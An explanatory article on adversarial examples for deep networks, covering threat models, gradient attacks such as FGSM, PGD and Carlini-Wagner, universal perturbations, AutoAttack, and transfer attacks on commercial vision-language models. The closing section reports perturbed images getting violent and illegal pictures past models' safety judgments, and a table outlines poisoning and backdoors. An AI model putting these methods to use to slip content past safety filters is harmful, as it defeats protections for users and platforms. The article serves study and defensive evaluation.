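# Adversarial Examples: How Small Input Changes Exploit Quirks of Deep Neural Networks, and Why the Risk Is Hard to Rule Out Before Deployment

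## What is an adversarial example, and when is it a security problem?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known cases, a neural network recognises the object in a photograph, but reports a different object after an attacker adds a faint pattern that few viewers would notice. Models that process sound, video, text and computer files have the same weakness. Researchers have known about it in deep neural networks since 2013, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, still lists defence against it among the field's well-known challenges.

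### Classifiers and their training

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class it can choose from. The class with the highest score is its output class. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The scores for a given image depend on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large network has millions or billions of them.

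Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class of a labeled image a low score. At each step, they compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and move all the weights slightly the opposite way. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. Developers don't specify which features of an image the network should use. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same kind of calculation to find which change to the *image* would raise the loss. Most attacks on networks with known weights start with this calculation.

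A deep network is made up of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each position in a layer is called a unit. The network's internal representation of an input is the whole pattern of activations that the input produces.

### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to an input x, and y for the correct label. Suppose the model gets x right. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

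- f(x + δ) ≠ y,
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and
- y is still the correct label of x + δ.

Here δ is the perturbation, the change the attacker adds. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The mathematics doesn't guarantee the third condition, so whoever sets ε has to keep it small enough that no allowed change could really turn a cat into a dog. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends using the largest ε that meets this requirement.

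A common budget for small images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any one value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The attacker may move each of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Even within this limit, a value in the middle of the range has 17 possible settings, and the attacker can choose each value separately, which gives 17³⁰⁷² combinations, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

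Other norms measure the size of a change differently. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, and an attacker limited to that length could instead switch three values from 0 to 255 and leave the other 3,069 alone. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain that ℓ1 limits tend to produce a few strongly altered pixels, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits spread slight changes over the whole image.

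None of these norms measures how large a change looks to a person. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most pictures, is a large change in every such norm.

The definition gives two measures of a model's accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget, so an input doesn't count if even one δ among the 10³⁷⁸⁰ causes an error. A network can have 98% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Nobody can try all the perturbations, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs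 that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause more errors.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy figure assumes a particular attacker, and the threat model describes that attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, insists on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible to refute by experiment or refutable by any experiment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

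An attacker may want the classifier to make any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(x_adv) ≠ y, where C is the classifier, x_adv is the adversarial example and y is the true class. It writes the targeted goal as C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker chose. Getting a cat classified as anything other than a cat is easier than getting it classified as a dog, because any attack that achieves the second also achieves the first.

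Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights. Few real attackers have full access. White-box tests are still the most common in research because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. The term "black box" somewhat overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels.

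The attacker's capabilities include the budget ε, but also the stage at which the attacker can interfere:

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial example | Any error, or a chosen one | Weights and gradients | The input, when the model is in use |
| Black-box adversarial example | The same | Outputs at most | The input, when the model is in use |
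| Data poisoning | Poor accuracy overall, or errors on selected inputs | Varies | Training data |
| Backdoor | A chosen error whenever a trigger appears | Varies | Usually training data, and later the input |
| Privacy attack | Information about the model or its training data | Often outputs only | Nothing; the attacker sends queries |

The difference between the first two rows and the next two matters most for prevention. Poisoning and backdoor attacks both corrupt the training data. In a backdoor attack, the corrupted data teaches the model to associate a trigger, such as a small sticker, with a particular class, and the attacker later shows the model that trigger. Strict control over the training data would prevent both attacks, but not adversarial examples, which occur even in networks that honest developers have trained on uncorrupted data.

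Adversarial examples also differ from a model's everyday failures. Ordinary mistakes, such as misclassifying a blurred or ambiguous photograph, occur without anyone looking for them and are already reflected in clean accuracy. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a road sign in fog when all the training images show clear weather, are very different from anything the model has learned to handle. An adversarial example is very close to an input that the model classifies correctly, and someone finds it by deliberately searching for an error.

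### From spam filters to deep networks

People were evading classifiers long before deep learning. Early statistical spam filters gave every word a weight, positive if the word was typical of spam and negative if it was typical of legitimate mail, and blocked a message when the sum passed a threshold. Spammers soon learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and pad their messages with innocent words. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this as a game in which each side has costs. The spammer alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the alteration costs, and avoids changes that would leave the message unable to sell anything.

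Padding spam with extra words works only if the words are well chosen. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, described a 2004 experiment in which random words got just 0.04% of spam messages past a filter. When a hidden image in each message showed whether it had arrived, 10,000 attempts on a single recipient were enough to find a small set of words that worked. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words the attack needed against filters trained on hundreds of thousands of Hotmail messages. They scaled the word weights so that the median blocked message scored 1 above the threshold. A word with weight −0.01 then provides 1% of the reduction that message needs, and adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of all blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words was counterproductive. With words common in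 ordinary English but rare in spam, 150 or fewer were enough to get half the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter, and 30 were enough for an attacker who could send it test messages.

These filters were linear, meaning they only added up weights, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive evasion succeeded on 0.025% of the files. The researchers who ran the test credited the nonlinearity, but they had used an attack better suited to linear models. Later that year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the classifier's own gradient and evaded nonlinear detectors too, including small neural networks. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough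 to evade their linear detector. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 sample files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the target detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep networks while trying to find out what such networks learn. They reported two findings in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

The first concerned single units, which earlier researchers had interpreted by collecting the images that activate each unit most and looking for what those images share. Szegedy and colleagues did the same, then tried random combinations of units. These gave equally coherent sets of images, such as handwritten digits with the same kind of round stroke. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations. They judged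 the sets by eye, without a numerical score.

For the second finding, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected visible alterations to the object or its background. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average perturbation over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures they displayed as "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet a digit classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

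They also tested whether the errors were specific to one network. They split 60,000 training images of digits into halves and trained a network on each half. Perturbations that made the first network misclassify every test image made the second misclassify only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of equal size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks shared much of the same weakness despite having no training images in common, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

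The paper already linked poor understanding of deep networks to their vulnerability. According to its abstract, the flexibility of these networks "causes them to learn uninterpretable solutions" with counter-intuitive properties, and both findings are examples of such properties. The link was a conjecture, since no experiment in the paper tested it.

Its way of posing the problem also led, in Biggio and Roli's view, to the lasting misconception that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. The smallest successful change is a good measure of how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there and will change the input further, where possible, to make the error more certain.

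### When the error matters

A model's error becomes a security problem when someone gains from it, that person can influence the input, and the model's output triggers an action, such as letting a message into an inbox, unlocking a door or keeping a car from braking. A misread digit in a laboratory harms nobody. A sealed camera on a production line may use the same weak network as a face-recognition gate, but no outsider can choose what the camera films.

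In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined plausible attacks and found no compelling case in which the attacker had to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. People on a banned list who want to get past a face-recognition camera must avoid looking odd to the guards, but they can still choose among many disguises. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. In the much-discussed case of a stop sign with faint markings, a vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

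This result was awkward because researchers had already proposed more than fifty defences against small, norm-bounded perturbations, many of them motivated by security. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* accepts the criticism and calls the norm-bounded setting a toy game, worth studying because its rules are clear and defenders still found it extremely hard to win. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it limits what a good score can mean. An attacker who can make large changes to the pixels can also make small ones, so a network that fails at 8/255 fails against that attacker too. But a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 could still misread a cropped picture.

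## How does an attacker who has the model compute a perturbation?

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate a harmful change to an input instead of guessing one. The calculation is easiest to follow in a linear model.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a linear model sorts pictures into cats and dogs. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A positive score means dog and a negative score means cat. Adding a perturbation δ to a picture of a cat changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. The first term is fixed, so the attacker looks for the δ that makes w·δ as large as possible.

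Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best choice is to add ε to each value with a positive weight and subtract ε from each value with a negative weight, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. In symbols, δ = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) has +1 for every positive weight and −1 for every negative one.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The change to each value adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together the changes add 0.96. A cat picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.46, and the model classifies it as a dog.

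Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide the direction of each change. This perturbation is as large as the first one in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, but most of its effects cancel out. It typically moves the score by only about 0.0003 × √3072, or 0.017, because the typical size of a random sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The cat picture still scores about −0.5. The computed perturbation moves the score √3072 ≈ 55 times as far as noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw in deep networks, where heavy noise did less damage than much smaller computed perturbations.

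### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but close to a given image the loss changes almost in proportion to small changes in the input. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y, and g for the gradient of J with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry per input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a small δ,

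J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w, so the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget is

δ = ε·sign(g).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method. The attacker needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With an ℓ2 budget, the best δ is g itself, scaled to length ε.

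For a two-class linear classifier, the method gives exactly the most damaging perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test images and 99% of the attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large perturbation, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white. With the same ε on all ten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a deep network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another deep network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed values.

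The perturbation can also be far too small to see. GoogLeNet is a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues changed its classification of one photograph using ε = 0.007. Because the network rescales its inputs, this value corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that the networks' extreme nonlinearity produces adversarial examples in rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images. Designers choose units that behave linearly over wide ranges because they make networks easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input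 and passes a positive input on unchanged.

They supported this by moving an image steadily along the attack direction and recording the class scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which would be unexpected if errors occurred only in tiny regions of the input space. They also tested a strongly nonlinear model, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images.

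Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score the attacker has to overcome. They enlarged the pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each version. The extra inputs gave the attacker no advantage, since making either classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

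They also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to at least mid-grey, at which point a person would no longer be sure of the class either. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

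Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear within certain regions of the input space, and its slope changes at their borders. The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds every border on the straight line between two inputs. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region, but the line between them crossed many regions. On one of the two datasets, the attack direction typically crossed about 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction did. These regions could still have had similar slopes, so the researchers also compared gradients. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%.

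They concluded that they had falsified the explanation's basic assumption. Their result does rule out the strict version, in which the gradient is constant, but a weaker version still holds, and the attack only needs the loss to rise overall in the chosen direction. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the score of the attacker's chosen class along straight lines from 1,000 images in each of two datasets to their adversarial versions, and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because a gradient has thousands of entries, and most can change a great deal while the slope along one particular line stays about the same.

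The comparison with random noise also still holds, since it doesn't depend on the size of the original score. But "too linear" is a poor description of what is wrong with the networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer borders than ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear. The linear argument explains how a small perturbation can have a large effect, but not why ordinary training leaves networks so sensitive to particular patterns. Researchers have proposed other explanations for that sensitivity.

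### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The advantage is greatest when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner tried to make an ImageNet network assign images to randomly chosen classes. The single-step method succeeded on 2% of the images, and a version with repeated small steps succeeded on 99%.

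The standard form of the repeated attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail. Each step follows the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the image, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

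1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image. This is the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. If a value is now more than ε away from its original setting, put it back at the limit. Do the same with values that have left the valid range for an image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, often between 7 and 100.
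5. If the attack has failed, restart it from a different random point.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 105, and the first step raises it to 107. The second step would raise it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. By the third step the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If it has, the third step lowers the value to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have set the value to 92 or 108 using only the first gradient.

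The word "descent" in the name is slightly confusing, because in an untargeted attack the attacker increases the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker does descend, reducing the loss for the chosen wrong class.

The random start matters because gradient steps can lead to a point where no small move raises the loss, even though a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs found many widely separated perturbations with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there could be rare perturbations with much higher loss that gradient steps don't reach.

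An attacker often doesn't need the extra strength against an ordinary network. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small network that classified 91.6% of 10,000 test pictures of clothing correctly. After 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.1 and three random starts, the network classified none of them correctly. In single runs on 3,000 pictures that the network had originally classified correctly, failures peaked sharply at the first step. This was one small network on one simple dataset, but such complete failure is typical of networks without special training.

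Repeated steps matter more against networks trained on attacked inputs. One such CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

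### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most harmful one within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack fixes the goal, a chosen wrong class t, and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the model is from assigning class t. Carlini and Wagner define f as the highest score of any other class minus the score of class t. While another class leads, f is positive and the attacker gains by reducing it. Once class t leads by a margin κ that the attacker has chosen, f stops falling and only the size of δ matters. For their squared-length ℓ2 version, they replace ‖δ‖ with its square.

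The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the first few steps towards the wrong class overshoot and make the perturbation larger than necessary. The attacker finds a good value by repeated trial, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

The result must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and search over u instead. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the image stays valid for any u, and the search needs no projection.

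They compared seven versions of f and found that the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst. Among the worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier attackers had mostly used. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a class. It is nearly flat around a confidently classified image and becomes steep closer to an error, so no single value of c works well throughout the search. The same flatness had helped make a defence called defensive distillation look almost unbreakable, but the new attack succeeded against it every time.

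The attack also succeeded on every image the researchers tried against undefended networks. Getting a network to assign an ImageNet photograph to a randomly chosen class took an average ℓ∞ change of 0.006, or between one and two of the 255 steps. Even the least likely class took an average of only 0.01. An attacker can raise κ to make the network more confident in the wrong class, but the perturbation will be larger.

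### One perturbation for many inputs

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern v that would change a network's classification of most images. They started with v = 0 and went through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the network still gave an image plus v its original class, they computed the smallest extra change that would alter the class, added it to v, and projected v back within the budget. They went through the set repeatedly until v changed the class of a large enough share of the images.

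They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each value to change by at most 10 of the 255 steps, and tested it on 50,000 others. The same pattern changed the answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the network. These figures slightly overstate the number of new errors, because they include changed answers on images that the network had already misclassified. Even a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30% of the new images.

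The network assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the image space, which makes them easy to reach from many different images. Going through the training images in a different order gave a clearly different pattern that met the same requirements, so blocking one known pattern would not remove the weakness.

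An attacker can also use PGD to find a universal perturbation by replacing the loss on one image with the average loss over many. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that drawing a new random sample of images at each step is enough. This takes longer than attacking a single image, but the attacker only has to do it once. They can then add the perturbation to new images, such as later frames from a camera, without computing another gradient.

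### AutoAttack

Testers need an attack that works without careful tuning. PGD depends heavily on its step size, and the cross-entropy loss can fail because of rounding. If a developer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the top class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

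*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed both problems. Its attack, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps to explore the whole budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. The paper also introduced a loss that divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves that ratio unchanged.

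AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, one for each loss, with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that two defended networks still classified correctly, with ε = 0.031.

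| Attack | Network of Atzmon and colleagues | Network of Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 40.22% | 18.50% |

The first network would have looked almost perfectly robust if tested only with cross-entropy Auto-PGD, as would the second if tested only with FAB. The second network's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, nearly three times the figure from the combined attacks.

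Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published defences that used no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. In 13 cases it was more than ten points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and it soon took on that role. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard used it to score more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy estimate for each model, because an attack designed for a particular defence may find errors that a fixed set of attacks misses.

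### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the model's weights and a description of how its layers fit together, but doesn't need the training data or have to pay for training. Computing a universal perturbation also requires some sample images.

Finding a perturbation takes relatively little computation. The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and 20 steps of PGD take about 20 of each. The Carlini–Wagner attack is much slower. In experiments comparing versions of f, Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 trial values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Yet they reported in 2016 that every attack they tested, including their own, took at most a few minutes per image. A graphics processor could run their ℓ2 attack on hundreds of images at once.

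The main obstacle is therefore getting the weights, but developers have published the weights of many models, including large general-purpose ones, some of which interpret images. Anyone who downloads such a model can compute its gradients. The attacker can then search for as long as necessary on a private computer, without sending the developer queries that might look suspicious, and try the finished perturbation on products that use the same model. Even if the developer stops distributing the weights, people who have already downloaded them can keep using their copies.

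## How can an attacker succeed without seeing inside the model?

Many commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so an attacker can't compute the models' gradients. The attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target. A second method is to send the target many slightly different inputs and work out from its answers which changes bring it closer to an error. This second method takes far fewer inputs if the target returns a score for each class than if it returns only a label.

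### Computing the perturbation on another model

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen perturbations computed on one network cause errors in another, an effect called transfer. To exploit it, an attacker needs a surrogate, a model they own and use in place of the target. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers that ran on commercial services. They sent inputs to a classifier, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and computed perturbations on the surrogate. The classifiers misclassified most of the altered images. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) still counted the surrogate as a weak point, because attackers often had to design it carefully or even needed part of the target's training data.

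Attackers now seldom have to train one. Most models that read both images and text contain a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Anyone can download encoders such as CLIP, whose developers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three versions of CLIP as surrogates. They took a source picture x and a target picture z with different content, and looked for a small perturbation that would make the surrogates give x + δ nearly the same embedding as z. With m surrogates f₁ to fₘ, the attacker maximises

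(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(T(x + δ)), fⱼ(T′(z)) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. T and T′ each take a random crop of the picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge the crop to full size. The attacker draws new crops at every step and otherwise proceeds much as in PGD.

Averaging over surrogates and crops helps because each gradient mixes a direction that works widely with one that works only for that surrogate or crop. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, write the gradient from crop k as μ + ξₖ, where μ is the shared part and ξₖ is specific to the crop. The average of K gradients keeps μ at full size, while its variance is at most

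σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρ·σ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If these are uncorrelated, averaging ten crops cuts the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.2, it falls only to 28%. The same reasoning applies to surrogates, so an attacker gains more from models that differ than from near copies.

Crops matter so much because many encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, and moving the picture by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients of overlapping crops within their shared region. When that region made up less than 80% of the crops' combined area, the cosine similarity of the gradients fell below 0.1. A perturbation fitted to one position of the grid can therefore lose its effect on a model that divides or resizes the picture differently. Li and colleagues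 saw such overfitting when they left out cropping, which brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but gave the lowest success rate on the commercial models.

### How well transfer works on commercial models

Li and colleagues tested their attack on 100 pairs of pictures with ε = 16/255 and 300 steps. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

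Later attacks improved on this one. Zhao and colleagues averaged ten crops at each step and also matched the picture to a few others that resembled the target. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched activations from several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varied brightness and colour balance during the computation. The table gives success rates with ε = 16/255.

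| Attack | Surrogates | Similarity required | Success rate by target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | Above 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 CLIP encoders | Above 0.3 | Grok 4.7 98%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95%, GPT-6 Luna 76%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, GPT-6 Astra 60% |
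| Nie and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | Above 0.5 | Grok 4.3 86%, Qwen 3.5 83%, Claude 4.6 82%, Gemini 3.1 81%, Kimi K2.5 80%, GPT-5.4 77% |
| Jia and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders and 2 other models | At least 0.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 82%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81%, Claude Opus 5 76%, GPT-5.5 70%, GPT-5.4 67%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different surrogates, thresholds and numbers of pictures. The rows still show that newer models aren't always harder to attack. In 2025, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded least often on the Claude models. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same attack on later models, it succeeded 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. Another attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded more often on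 Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

Nie and colleagues also measured how much the averaging helps. On the six models in their row of the table, the average success rate was 81.4% with three surrogates and 60.0% with one. Using three crops per step instead of ten lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 71.7%, but cut the computing time from about 245 to 86 seconds per picture on a single graphics card.

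Success rates depend heavily on how success is measured. A score of 0.3 or 0.5 means only that the model roughly describes the target picture's main subject. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with keywords, and GPT-4o's descriptions matched all of them in only 13% of cases. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the strongest attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3.3% to 15.0% of pictures, depending on the commercial model.

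Some attacks can succeed without controlling exactly how a model describes a picture. To get a banned picture past a filter, for example, an attacker only needs the filter to judge it safe. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual, shocking and illegal pictures and asked commercial models whether the pictures were unsafe. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the original pictures as unsafe but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

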